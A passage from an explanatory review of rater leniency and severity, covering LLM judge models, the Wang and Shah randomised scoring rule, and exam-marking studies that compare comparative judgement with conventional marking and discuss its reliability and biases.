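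Even an elaborate model needs raters to overlap. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five ratings per output, but say repeated ratings alone aren't enough. If one team of five raters scores half the essays and another five score the rest, every essay has five ratings, but a harsh team with good essays could produce the same scores as a lenient team with poor ones.

### Rater effects in AI evaluation

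Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the correction on data OpenAI had collected to evaluate summaries. Fifteen trained raters gave 6,312 ratings to summaries of 639 news articles, scoring coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several language models and human writers. Agreement between raters was modest, ranging from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also tended to give scores near the middle of the scale.

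T5, which had no training on human feedback, was the best language model by raw average. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish argue that some systems had looked good because lenient raters scored them, while severe raters, including Rater 10, had scored the larger of the two human-feedback models.

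There are reasons to doubt the new ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a harsh rater should have lowered every system's average by about the same amount. Correcting for severity should then have changed the ranking very little, though correcting for how raters use the steps of the scale could still matter because so many scores were 7s. The model was also fitted to each system separately, because a joint model that included the systems could not be estimated. Separate fits can't distinguish a good system with harsh raters from a weaker one with lenient raters unless something sets a common zero point. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the results a proof of concept, and the new ranking should be treated as no more than that.

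The evidence on *judge models*, language models that replace human raters, is cleaner because every judge can score every essay. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 judge models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on its scale from 0 to 1000. The judges' average scores spanned 219 points, from 30 above the human average to 189 below it. Yet all 12 had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because a correlation doesn't measure severity and stays the same when a judge lowers every score by the same amount.

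On four sets of English essays, the harshest and most lenient of 11 judges differed by 15–33% of the score range, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Standard deviations give a fairer comparison, because the first figure comes from the extremes of 11 judges and the second from a single pair of people. Using standard deviations, Sunkavalli still found that severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the judges as between the human raters.

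Sunkavalli then corrected the ENEM scores using 100 essays that people had also scored. The pass and fail figures below are for the harshest of the cheaper judges, with an illustrative pass mark of 600:

| Correction | Typical error, averaged over judges | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 points | 56% | 1% |
| Subtract the judge's average offset | 160 points | 10% | 16% |
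| Also adjust the spread | 154 points | 10% | 16% |
| Match the whole distribution of scores | 178 points | 14% | 14% |

Removing the offset greatly changed which essays passed, but the judge still misclassified about a quarter of them. Most of the typical error also remained, because the judges disagreed with the human scores about which essays were better. The most flexible correction, which allows the judge's scale to bend, had a larger typical error than subtracting the offset. It had only 100 essays to learn from and fitted some of the noise.

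A single offset may also be the wrong kind of correction. On two of the four English sets, the judges were more severe with stronger essays than with weaker ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse.

Correction made much less difference when Sunkavalli ranked the judges by how well they agreed with people. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but even the largest reversal was well within what random relabelling could produce. The test could only have detected large reversals, so some smaller ones may be real.

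Sachdeva and Boudol also found that the levels of ratings shifted more than the order of the comments. They asked nine language models ten questions about each of a set of social media comments, on matters such as insult, dehumanisation and violence. They then placed the models on a scale built from the ratings of 11,143 people. All nine were more inclined than the median person to label comments as hateful. But when they built a scale from the models' ratings alone, its ordering of the comments correlated with the human ordering at 0.916.

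A single severity value didn't fully describe each model. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, severity differed significantly from the model's overall level. The models also rated comments as hateful more readily when the comments were about certain groups, such as Muslims. If a model is more severe with one kind of comment than another, its severity doesn't cancel out when it compares the two.

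Not every study finds a large offset. *Judging the Judges*, a conference paper from April 2026, reports that a language model scoring English essays had about the same overall severity as a human expert. An analyst therefore has to estimate the correction for the model and task at hand rather than reuse one from elsewhere.

### Scales of any shape

All these corrections assume that people's scales have a particular form. Wang and Shah set out to refute the common belief that, without this assumption, only the order of each person's scores is useful. In their setting, an adversary who wants the analyst to fail can choose any increasing scale for each reviewer.

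Their basic case has two papers and two reviewers, and each reviewer scores one paper assigned at random. Neither reviewer ranks the two papers, so anyone who relies only on rankings has to guess which is better, and will be right half the time.

The obvious alternative, picking the paper with the higher score, can do no better than chance. If one reviewer always scores between 0 and 1 and the other always between 1 and 2, the paper assigned to the second reviewer always scores higher, though it is the better one only half the time.

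Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule, one that always gives the same answer for the same scores and assignment, can beat guessing in every case. Any rule other than "pick the higher score" must sometimes pick the lower-scored paper. The adversary can then give both reviewers the same scale and choose papers that produce those scores. The rule is then wrong for at least one of the two equally likely assignments, so it is right at most half the time.

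A rule that includes some randomness can do better. If the scores differ by g, pick the higher-scored paper with probability

(1 + w(g)) / 2

where w is any strictly increasing function that stays between 0 and 1, such as g / (1 + g). The rule usually picks the higher score, and does so more reliably when the gap is large.

In the first section's example, the generous rater would give essays A and B a 9 and an 8, and the harsh rater would give them a 5 and a 4. If the generous rater gets A and the harsh rater gets B, A scores 9 and B scores 4. With that gap of 5, the rule correctly picks A 91.7% of the time. If the raters are swapped, A scores 5 and B scores 8. With that gap of 3 in B's favor, the rule picks A only 12.5% of the time. The two assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right 52.1% of the time.

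This works because the generous rater's lead over the harsh rater is larger when the generous rater has the better essay. Swapping the essays to give the generous rater the better one raises the generous score and lowers the harsh one, whatever the shape of the two scales. The belief that only rankings are informative is therefore wrong, because the size of the gap contains information about quality that no ranking holds, and using it beats guessing in every case.

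The same idea extends to A/B tests, in which different users rate two versions of a product. Wang and Shah show that for some sets of scales, comparing means or medians can do no better than guessing, no matter how many users take part. Pairing the users at random, applying the randomised rule to each pair and taking a majority vote always does better than guessing. They also prove a version for longer lists, where the scores help order neighbouring items that the available rankings leave undecided.

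The gain is always above zero, but it can be arbitrarily small. If the generous rater scored everything 100 points higher than the harsh one instead of 4, the gaps would be 101 and 99, and the rule would be right about 50.005% of the time.

The rule that protects against strange scales also makes avoidable errors when the scales are fine. In one of Wang and Shah's simulations, it made about 9% fewer errors than guessing when one reviewer was biased and about 25% fewer when both were perfectly calibrated. With both calibrated, picking the higher score would have made no errors.

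The proof also assumes random assignment, as centring does, and it assumes that every reviewer's scores follow the same true order of quality, which excludes differences in taste. Wang and Shah have peer review in mind, where people take time over each judgement. They accept that in quick online tasks people's scores may not match their rankings, and that rankings are often easier and faster to give.

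### A theory that favours comparisons

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*. They study how much feedback a system needs to learn which action is best in each situation, such as which response to give to a prompt. In their model, an increasing function distorts the true values in a person's ratings but not in their comparisons, which follow the Bradley-Terry model.

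The main example is a person whose average rating is the square of a response's true value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two poor responses worth 0.1 and 0 then get average ratings of 0.01 and 0, and it takes many noisy ratings to detect such a small gap. In this example, the expected loss from choosing a worse response shrinks with the fourth root of the number of ratings, but with the square root of the number of comparisons. Halving the loss therefore takes about 16 times as many ratings but only about four times as many comparisons.

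The provable advantage of comparisons depends on the assumption that the distortion affects ratings but not comparisons. Ji and colleagues test this by applying the same distortion to both. In a simple case with two responses, comparisons lose that advantage, and ratings need fewer samples unless the ratings are extremely noisy. This result is somewhat unfair to comparisons because the simulated people are very indecisive. True values lie between 0 and 1, so in their Bradley-Terry model the best possible response beats the worst only 73% of the time.

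A direct comparison avoids the distortion if it arises only when a person turns an impression into a number, but not if it is already in the impression. Ji and colleagues take the practical success of preference-based training as a sign that comparisons contain less bias. This is weak evidence, because the success could have other causes, such as people finding comparisons easier.

Their theory also leaves out leniency, excluding constant shifts in the ratings as trivial because adding 2 to every score doesn't change which response is best. This is true for one person, but not when harsh and generous people rate different responses, and they leave groups of annotators to future work. So the theory gives a reason to prefer comparisons when people's scales are bent, but it doesn't address differences in leniency, which most often motivate the switch to comparisons.

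The two results are compatible because the studies compare different things. Wang and Shah compare scores with the rankings derived from them, which can't hold more information than the scores. Ji and colleagues compare asking people for scores with asking them to choose directly, and a person's direct choice may differ from the one their scores imply.

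## Evidence from exam marking

Exam researchers are well placed to test whether people judge essays better by comparing them in pairs than by marking them one at a time. They have many essays, experienced examiners, and the same candidates' results in other exams to check the scores against.

### How a comparative judgement exercise runs

Pollitt bases his case for comparative judgement on the claim that comparing cancels out a judge's leniency. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, quotes his 2004 argument that when a judge compares two performances, "the judge's standard cancels out".

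Whitehouse and Pollitt tried pairwise comparison on 564 essays about river flood management from an AS-level geography exam, which students in England usually take at 17. They asked 23 teachers and examiners to make at least 150 comparisons each, working online over 15 days. The judges read two short statements about what is important in geography, instead of a mark scheme, and then decided which essay in each pair showed more of it.

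Software paired the essays at random in the first round, and in the next two rounds it paired essays with the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. From the fourth round, it used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate each essay's quality and paired essays with similar estimates. This is *adaptive* CJ, because earlier results determine later pairs. The aim is to avoid wasting time on comparisons between a very good essay and a very poor one, where the result is easy to predict. To save reading time, each new pair also kept one essay from the judge's previous pair. The judges made 3,519 comparisons in total, about 12 per essay, which covered 2.2% of the possible pairs.

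The model also makes it possible to check the judges. Suppose it gave an essay a probability p of winning, but the judge chose the other one. The size of the surprise is then

√(p / (1 − p))

An upset when p is 0.8 scores 2, the usual threshold for calling a judgement a misfit, and an upset when p is 0.9 scores 3. Only 1.7% of the geography judgements scored above 2. Averaging each judge's squared scores shows whose choices differ from the rest. By the stricter of two thresholds, four of the 23 judges stood out, and three of them had no relevant examining experience. An exam board could give such judges feedback, or discard their choices and have others repeat the comparisons.

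Leniency can't cause misfit, because it doesn't affect a judge's choices. A misfitting judge must be careless or have a different idea of what makes a good essay. Judges also differ in how well they can tell similar essays apart, but these are differences in decisiveness, which don't cancel, so Whitehouse and Pollitt go too far when they say that the method removes them too.

Asking for a comparison doesn't guarantee that judges think comparatively. Whitehouse (2013), in *Testing the validity of judgements about geography essays*, analysed the short notes judges typed after 92% of their choices. About 34% of the notes praised the winning essay by comparison with the loser, but 35% praised it in absolute terms, for instance for having two detailed case studies. Some judges may have rated each essay privately and then picked the one with the higher rating. A judge's leniency would still cancel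 out if they held both essays to the same standard. But if people compare this way, their marks should contain the same information as their choices.

### Building comparisons out of marks

The most direct test is Benton and Gallacher's *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018). They point out that CJ usually differs from ordinary marking in three ways at once. Judges compare essays instead of marking them, each essay gets many judgements instead of one, and a statistical model combines the results. If CJ does better, any of these differences could be responsible.

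To separate them, Benton and Gallacher used 150 essays of about 500 words each from a 2014 GCSE English Language exam (GCSEs are the main exams taken at 16 in England). In an earlier study by Bramley and Vitello, one group of experienced examiners had compared the essays in adaptively chosen pairs and another group had compared them in random pairs. For a different study, 17 other markers had each marked all 150 essays out of 40.

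Benton and Gallacher then turned the marks into "pseudo-comparisons". For each pair of essays that a judge had compared in the random-pair exercise, they looked up the marks that one of the 17 markers had given those two essays, using a different marker in place of each judge. They counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner, broke ties at random, and fitted the same kind of model to the results. The pseudo-comparisons therefore had the same pairs, number of judgements and analysis as the real ones, but they were derived from marks, without anyone comparing the essays.

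Each method was judged by how well its scores predicted the candidates' other results in English, which were their controlled assessment (coursework marked by teachers) and their whole English Literature GCSE. "Scaled" marks are standardised for each marker.

| Method | Judgements per essay | Examiner minutes per essay | Correlation with controlled assessment | Correlation with English Literature |
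|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark, raw | 1 | 7 | 0.482 | 0.540 |
| One mark, scaled | 1 | 7 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
| Two marks, raw | 2 | 14 | 0.556 | 0.620 |
| Two marks, scaled | 2 | 14 | 0.577 | 0.646 |
| CJ, adaptive pairs | 14.4 | 25.2 | 0.512 | 0.578 |
| CJ, random pairs | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.572 | 0.611 |
| Pseudo-comparisons | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.562 | 0.650 |
| Average of all 17 marks | 17 | 119 | 0.660 | 0.740 |

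Both forms of CJ predicted the other results better than a single raw mark did. Scaling the marks removed almost all of adaptive CJ's advantage. It also removed a third of random-pair CJ's advantage on controlled assessment and half on English Literature. This part of the benefit comes from putting markers on a common scale, which didn't require any comparisons.

The pseudo-comparisons did about as well as the real ones, slightly worse on one measure and slightly better on the other. With the same number of judgements and the same analysis, comparing the essays side by side made no clear difference. Benton and Gallacher conclude that CJ works because it collects many judgements and combines them well.

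The CJ judges had marked this exam paper before and the 17 markers hadn't, which may have put marking at a disadvantage. On the other hand, the markers spent four times as long on each essay as the judges, who took 3.5 minutes to compare two. Even so, comparing produced wins and losses of about the same quality as marking did.

However, a mark contains more information than a win or a loss. Averaging all 17 marks gave correlations of 0.660 and 0.740, compared with 0.562 and 0.650 for pseudo-comparisons built from the same marks. The pseudo-comparisons used only about 13 markers per essay, but averaging 13 marks should work nearly as well as averaging 17. Most of the drop in correlation must therefore come from recording only which essay got the higher mark, not how much higher it was.

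Marking was the more efficient method in this study because of the information in each mark. Random-pair CJ took a little longer than marking every essay three times would have, but predicted the other results only about as well as marking them twice. The marking time is a rough estimate, based on a questionnaire that asked markers how long they took over two questions together. But marking would have to take nearly 12 minutes per essay, rather than the estimated 7, for double marking to take as long as random-pair CJ.

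Only 128 candidates had controlled assessment results and 121 had English Literature results, so chance could easily move any of these correlations by 0.06. The small differences between random-pair CJ, pseudo-comparisons and double marking are therefore weak evidence that any one of them is better, and even CJ's advantage over a single raw mark could be partly due to chance. The study also covers only one writing task in one subject, and Benton and Gallacher expect CJ to suit some kinds of work better than others.

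They did check whether the two methods rewarded the same things. Scores from random-pair CJ correlated at 0.80 with the average mark. Noise in the CJ scores would have kept the correlation from rising much above 0.85 even if both methods measured exactly the same skill. CJ judges were also no more likely than the principal examiner to favour long essays.

In the geography study, by contrast, the CJ scores correlated at only 0.63 with the original marks. Much of the disagreement probably comes from unreliable marking rather than from judges and markers valuing different things. For a similar geography question, two markers' scores had correlated at just 0.59. With marking that unreliable, even error-free CJ scores would be expected to correlate with the marks at no more than √0.59, or about 0.77.

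### Accuracy and time in other studies

Steedle and Ferrara (2016), in *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring*, note that CJ removes some scorer biases and may need less training, which would let more teachers take part. According to Benton and Gallacher, Steedle and Ferrara found that CJ had more predictive value than ordinary scoring, an advantage similar to the one in the GCSE study.

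England's exam regulator, Ofqual, also compared CJ with marking and with rank ordering, in which examiners put a set of essays in order (Holmes, Black and Morin, in *Marking reliability studies 2017*). Schools Week's *New method of exams marking could transform teachers workload* reported Ofqual's finding that paired comparison predicted as accurately as double marking, or as two examiners rank ordering, in significantly less time. This agrees with Benton and Gallacher's finding on accuracy but is the opposite of their finding on time.

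The difference could arise because marking times vary between tasks. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) cites a study by Pollitt of primary-school writing in which the faster half of the judges took 3 minutes 15 seconds per comparison, while marking a script in detail would have taken 15 to 20 minutes. Each script was in about 16 comparisons, and each comparison covers two scripts, so CJ at that speed takes about 26 minutes per script, which is less than marking it twice. The paper also cites a study of reports on a chemistry experiment, where a comparison took 33 seconds and marking a report took 51. With each report in 13 comparisons, CJ would take longer than marking it four times.

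Comparing all the essays in a national exam would take many hours. Whitehouse and Pollitt estimated that comparing all four essays from each of the 23,000 candidates in their geography exam would take 31,800 hours, or 530 hours for each of the exam's 60 markers. This estimate includes some time when judges had left a pair open on the screen without working on it, but the total would still be large if that time were removed.

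Comparison might also be used to train examiners. Greatorex, Sutch and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating a new method for standardising essay marking using levels-based mark schemes*, had ten examiners mark 50 history essays after each of two kinds of training. In the usual training, they practised applying a mark scheme, while in the other they practised ranking essays from best to worst before giving marks. The usual training led to significantly more reliable marking, although ranking did slightly better at the two ends of the mark range. The examiners still had to turn their rankings into marks, so this was not a test of CJ. But it suggests that people's claimed talent for comparing doesn't automatically improve marking.

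### The dispute over reliability

The high reliability figures reported for CJ did much to attract interest in it. Kelly and colleagues cite a review by Steedle and Ferrara of 16 CJ exercises, in which reliability ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. The usual statistic, scale separation reliability, estimates how much of the spread in the essays' scores is real:

reliability = (variance of the scores − average error variance) / variance of the scores

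In the geography study, the scores had a standard deviation of 4.96 and a typical error of 0.81. Squaring these gives variances of 24.6 and 0.66, so the reliability was (24.6 − 0.66) / 24.6, or 0.97.

Whitehouse and Pollitt set this against the correlation of 0.59 between two markers on the similar question. That isn't a fair comparison, because each geography essay had taken part in about 12 comparisons, while 0.59 is the reliability of a single mark. A standard result, the Spearman-Brown formula, gives the reliability of an average of n marks when single marks have reliability r:

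n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r at 0.59, the average of 12 marks would have a reliability of about 0.95. Most of comparison's apparent advantage could therefore come from the number of judgements, as in Benton and Gallacher's study. However, 12 marks would take much longer to collect than 12 comparisons.

The 0.97 also came from adaptive CJ, which can make scores look more reliable than they are. Suppose judges compare eight equally good essays by tossing a coin. The first round produces four winners and four losers. If the software then pairs winners only with winners and losers only with losers, the four first-round comparisons remain the only ones that link the two groups, however many more the judges make. The winners won all four, so the model will score them far above the losers, even though the difference is due to chance.

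Real adaptive systems mix the groups more than this, but the problem remains. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce reliabilities above 0.8 from completely random data. The geography scale also looks stretched, because tired judges surely make mistakes more often than its scores imply. The best essay scored 10.5 and the worst −12.7, and in the Bradley-Terry model that gap of 23.2 means the worst essay would beat the best about once in 12 billion comparisons.

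Bramley and Vitello tested the explanation on the GCSE essays. The reported reliability was 0.97 for the adaptive exercise and 0.72 for the random one. They also had judges compare every possible pair within a subset of the essays to measure how far adaptive pairing had stretched the scale. Correcting for this lowered the adaptive exercise's reliability to 0.84. As the table shows, the random exercise predicted candidates' other results slightly better, despite its much lower reported reliability.

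A safer way to measure reliability is to have two panels judge the same work and compare their results. Kimbell, who worked on the project that developed adaptive CJ, describes several such tests. In two mathematics studies, the panels' results correlated at 0.86 and 0.87, close to the reported reliability of about 0.9. But in a study of International Baccalaureate essays, they correlated at only 0.64, although the reported reliability was 0.95. If 0.95 had been right, and both panels had been looking for the same qualities, the correlation should have been about 0.95 too.

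After the International Baccalaureate result, Rangel-Smith and Lynch investigated for the company running the software, which changed how it chose pairs. The original system aimed for pairs in which the model gave the better essay odds of about 2 to 1. Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended a minimum gap of 1.5 units, at which the better essay should win 82% of the time, and at least 15 rounds before relying on the reliability figure. Bramley told Kimbell that this was a sensible solution, but asked whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble when random pairs give a secure result with somewhat more judging.

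*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), however, argues that adaptive pairing can greatly worsen the bias in essays' estimated quality, and that existing statistical corrections don't deal with this adequately. It adds that No More Marking, the largest comparative judgement platform, stopped investigating an adaptive system of its own because of concerns about inflated reliability.

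*Adaptive Selection Algorithm and Standard Error Termination Rule in Comparative Judgement* (Gürel, Şahin and colleagues, 2025) studies an adaptive pairing system that stops the judging once the estimated error in the scores is small enough. It uses simulations with up to 1,000 pieces of work and a trial with 50 students. Chance results in early comparisons could be a problem for any such stopping rule if the error estimates don't account for how the software chose the pairs.

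This doesn't affect the cancellation of leniency, which works for both random and adaptive pairs. But it makes a reliability of 0.97 from an adaptive exercise poor evidence that CJ is better than marking.

### Examiners who favour their own exam

Leniency cancels because it applies equally to both scripts. A judge's preference for one exam board's scripts doesn't. Let b be the extra credit a judge gives to scripts from their own board. When a home script of quality s meets another board's script of quality t, the difference between the judge's impressions, leaving out noise, is

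(s + b + m) − (t + m) = (s − t) + b

Comparing two scripts removes the marker's leniency, m, but leaves the bias toward the home script, b. If the scripts are equally good and b is 0.5, the home script wins 62% of the time.

Pollitt and Elliott, in *Monitoring and investigating comparability*, looked for home bias in a study of three exams. Nine examiners, three from each exam, made 739 comparisons among 23 scripts, always between scripts from different exams. Pollitt and Elliott measured how surprising each examiner's choices were and found "no convincing evidence" of a general home bias, though they thought it might have affected one examiner.

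Their published tables point to a different conclusion. Counting the wins for each exam's scripts, according to who was judging, gives the following:

| Scripts from | Share of comparisons won when the exam's own examiners judged | Share won when other examiners judged |
|---|---|---|
| Exam X | 84% | 67% |
| Exam Y | 52% | 32% |
| Exam Z | 60% | 31% |

Every exam's scripts did much better with their own examiners. These "home" scripts won 312 of their 483 comparisons, while the average prediction errors in the tables imply that they should have won about 240, so the advantage isn't explained by those examiners seeing easier pairs. Pollitt and Elliott also list the 30 most surprising choices. Of the 19 that involved a home script, 16 went in its favour.

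The misfit test probably missed the pattern because it measured how large the surprises were, not which exam they favoured. Exam X had most of the best scripts, so when its examiners favoured X, they usually made the choice that the model predicted, and their bias made them look unusually consistent. Examiners from Y and Z made more surprising choices when they favoured their own scripts, and the two effects largely offset each other over the whole panel. Misfit checks in general have this weakness, because a judge whose bias favours strong work can pass them easily.

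Examiners may prefer scripts from their own exam out of loyalty, or because they know what its syllabus asks for and see merit that others miss, which would make this a taste difference. Comparing removes neither kind of preference. Researchers reduce the effect by recruiting equal numbers of examiners from each exam, so that the preferences roughly balance. Exam X's lead doesn't depend on its own examiners, because its scripts also won two-thirds of their comparisons when examiners from the other two exams judged.

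Other biases are harder to balance in this way. Benton and Gallacher quote a 1996 study by Pollitt and Murray in which judges compared videos of candidates taking a test of spoken English. The candidates' personalities, attractiveness, nationalities and cultural backgrounds influenced the judges to some extent. Checking for judges whose decisions don't fit with the others' won't reveal a preference for attractive candidates if nearly all judges share it.

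### Whose idea of quality

Kelly and colleagues accept that comparing cancels a marker's severity, but they dispute two other claims made for CJ: that people are naturally better at comparing than at judging in absolute terms, and that the combined view of expert judges is valid by definition.

To support the first claim, CJ researchers often cite the psychologist Donald Laming, who wrote that all judgements are comparisons of one thing with another. Kelly and colleagues point out that Laming went on to call these judgements "little better than ordinal", and devoted much of the same book to the flaws in human judgement. Thurstone's work also offers limited support, because his subjects compared things they could take in almost at once, such as short statements or samples of handwriting. Someone comparing two long essays has to remember the first while reading the second, and may rely on an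 internal standard instead.

Their objection to the second claim is more serious. In the study of chemistry reports, students and teachers judged the same work in separate groups. The students' scale had a reliability of 0.893 and the teachers' 0.874, but the students prioritized recalling facts and the teachers prioritized scientific explanation. Because the judges within each group agreed with one another, neither reliability nor misfit would have shown a problem. Someone has to decide on other grounds whose view should count.

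Kelly and colleagues also see a tension between the claim by CJ's supporters that it benefits from combining different expert views and their advice to remove judges who disagree too much with the rest. Without a mark scheme, it is also hard to explain a result to a candidate who has lost a university place because of it. Pollitt answers that the record of comparisons provides an audit trail and that more judges can look at a disputed script. Kelly and colleagues reply that making more comparisons doesn't show that any of them rested on appropriate criteria.

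Defenders of CJ can give up the first claim without losing much. Comparing cancels out leniency whether or not people are good at it, and in Benton and Gallacher's study CJ outperformed single marking even though the comparisons were no better than ones derived from marks. On the second, they can say that marking has the same problem. A mark scheme also reflects somebody's view of quality, and a single marker's taste affects a candidate's result more than any one judge's does when the result rests on a dozen comparisons. Some evidence also suggests that the choice of judges matters less than the chemistry study implies. Kelly and colleagues themselves cite a study by Jones and Wheadon in which untrained pupils aged 12 to 15 produced results that correlated well with those of experts.

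These replies don't fully answer the point about transparency, because a mark scheme is public and candidates can appeal against how a marker applied it. Asking judges to explain their choices would help. In the geography study, Whitehouse found that the judges' notes on candidates' knowledge mostly used the language of the mark scheme, although nobody had given it to them. But Whitehouse noted that judges get these shared criteria from examiner training, marking and the support that exam boards give teachers. If CJ replaced marking altogether, new judges would have fewer chances to learn the criteria.

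## Experiments that collect both ratings and comparisons

In Benton and Gallacher's study, one group of examiners compared the essays and another marked them. Other researchers have collected ratings and comparisons of the same items, often from the same people, and in several of these experiments people agreed more when they compared. Comparing cancels differences in leniency between people, which could explain the higher agreement, but only if leniency can affect the measure of agreement the researchers used.

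Leniency lowers agreement on exact scores but has no effect on correlations or rankings. The generous and harsh raters in the first section, for example, never gave an essay the same score, but their scores correlate perfectly. When comparisons do better than ratings on correlations or rankings, it is probably because they rest on more judgements or because they let people record differences too small to show up on a rating scale.

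### Fifteen experts and 150 paintings

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting to judge 150 paintings. Each of three categories had five experts and 50 paintings. The experts first scored every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared paintings on the same five aspects, covering 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category. They could call a pair a tie.

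The experts used the rating scale differently, even though they could look at reference paintings for each score. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this variation may come from the paintings, since each panel judged a different set.

The main result uses Kendall's W, which measures how closely several people's rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and aspect. But Zhao and colleagues calculated W from rankings derived separately from each expert's scores or choices. Raising all of an expert's scores equally doesn't change that expert's ranking, so differences in leniency can't explain the gap.

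Much of the gap may come from the number of judgements. For each aspect, an expert compared each painting with others about 24 times but rated it only once, so one careless rating affects the ranking much more than one careless comparison. The experts spent about 108 hours comparing and 7 hours rating, so they could have rated every painting about 15 times in the time they spent comparing.

A five-point scale also produces many ties. Even an expert who spreads 50 paintings evenly over the five scores leaves 18% of the pairs tied, and one who gives mostly 1s and 5s leaves more. Leniency can still affect the comparisons slightly, by changing which pairs are tied. Suppose an expert's impressions of two paintings are 3.4 and 2.6, which both round to 3. An expert who is more generous by 0.3 has impressions of 3.7 and 2.9, which round to 4 and 3, so only the second expert's scores show the difference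 that both experts see.

The other measures of agreement help to separate these explanations:

| Agreement between experts | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Spearman correlation between two experts' rankings | 0.739 | 0.621 |
| Kendall's τ between two experts' rankings | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Fleiss' κ on individual pairs | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agree | 42.4% | 28.7% |

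If every expert had used the five scores equally often, rounding would have lowered a Spearman correlation of 0.739 to about 0.71, which is about a quarter of the drop to 0.621. Uneven use of the scores would have lowered the correlation more.

Kendall's τ counts the pairs that two experts put in the same order and subtracts those they put in opposite orders. With the usual version, which adjusts for ties, agreement is only 0.02 higher for comparisons than for ratings. So when experts' ratings did separate two paintings, the experts agreed on the order almost as well as they did after making 612 comparisons each. This measure somewhat favors ratings, because the pairs that experts rate equally tend to be the difficult ones.

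Zhao and colleagues argue that their control analyses rule out the number of judgements as an explanation. One analysis converts each expert's ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs, then measures agreement on individual pairs with Fleiss' κ, which corrects for chance agreement. But those choices come from only 50 ratings per aspect, so the number of judgements still differs. This matters less for κ, because it scores each pair separately, and an expert's other 611 choices can't make up for a mistake on one. The gap between 0.373 and 0.306 is therefore the study's best evidence that comparing itself helps. Some of the gap still comes from ties, because κ counts a tie against a win as much of a disagreement as two opposite choices.

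Another control uses the same number of experts for each format. One expert's ranking correlates with the whole panel's at 0.860 for comparisons and 0.791 for ratings, but the amount of data is still unequal, with 612 comparisons against 50 ratings.

The order of the tasks may also have helped the comparisons, since the experts had studied and scored every painting before they compared any. The experiment suggests that comparing allows somewhat finer discrimination than rating, but the advantage is smaller than the gap in W implies.

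Ratings were still useful for setting the scale. Zhao and colleagues took paintings whose scores the experts agreed on and used them as fixed points for converting the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5. Two statistical methods then gave scores that differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without the fixed points.

### Studies in which leniency could matter

In *To Rate or Not To Rate*, Wolfert, Girard and colleagues (2021) used a measure that leniency does affect. They showed 100 online participants videos of an animated character gesturing as it spoke, made with three versions of a machine-learning model. For ten pairs of videos, each participant rated how human-like each video was from 1 to 5, and also picked the more human-like video of each pair or called the two equal. The order of the two formats varied between participants.

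Averaged over 12 participants, comparisons had a reliability of 0.77 and ratings had a reliability of 0.62. These figures are intraclass correlations for absolute agreement, which count it as error when one participant scores everything a point higher than another. Comparisons cancel such differences in leniency, which could explain some or all of the gain.

By the Spearman-Brown formula, the two figures correspond to a reliability of about 0.22 for one person's comparison and 0.12 for one person's rating. If removing leniency were the only effect of comparing, differences in leniency would have to make up roughly 45% of the variance in the ratings. That is a large share, but it is possible, since Harasym and colleagues found almost the same share among examiners of communication skills. Wolfert and colleagues could test this explanation by subtracting each participant's average from their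 ratings and measuring the reliability again.

In their study, both formats led to the same conclusions about the three versions of the model, and participants had no clear preference for either format. Comparing two videos took about 25 seconds and rating both took 31, but participants could play the two videos at the same time only when comparing.

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song et al., 2025) studied three ways of judging translations. In the standard method, annotators mark the errors in one translation at a time, and the researchers convert the marks into a score. In the second, which falls between rating and comparing, annotators see two translations side by side but still mark the errors in each. In the third, annotators only say which translation is better, which costs about a third less than the standard method.

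According to Zhao and colleagues, Song's team found higher agreement with side-by-side judging than with error marking on single translations. An intermediate format, in which annotators mark errors in two translations shown together, helps explain why. A strict annotator can still mark more errors than a lenient one in this format, and neither makes a choice between the translations that would cancel the effect of leniency. Any improvement in the error marks must therefore come from seeing both translations.

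Workplace raters may be lenient towards one person and not another. Brown, Inceoglu and Lin (2017), in *Preventing Rater Biases in 360-Degree Feedback by Forcing Choice*, used 4,675 assessments of 922 managers by the managers themselves and their bosses, peers and subordinates. The assessors judged 16 competencies in two formats. They rated each behaviour on a scale, and they also chose between behaviours that belonged to different competencies, a format known as forced choice.

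In the ratings, even competencies that should have been unrelated were highly correlated. Leniency can produce this pattern. If an assessor gives a well-liked manager an extra point on everything, that manager's scores for planning and creativity both rise, and across many managers the two competencies appear correlated. When the assessor instead has to choose which of two behaviours describes the manager better, the extra point applies to both and doesn't affect the choice.

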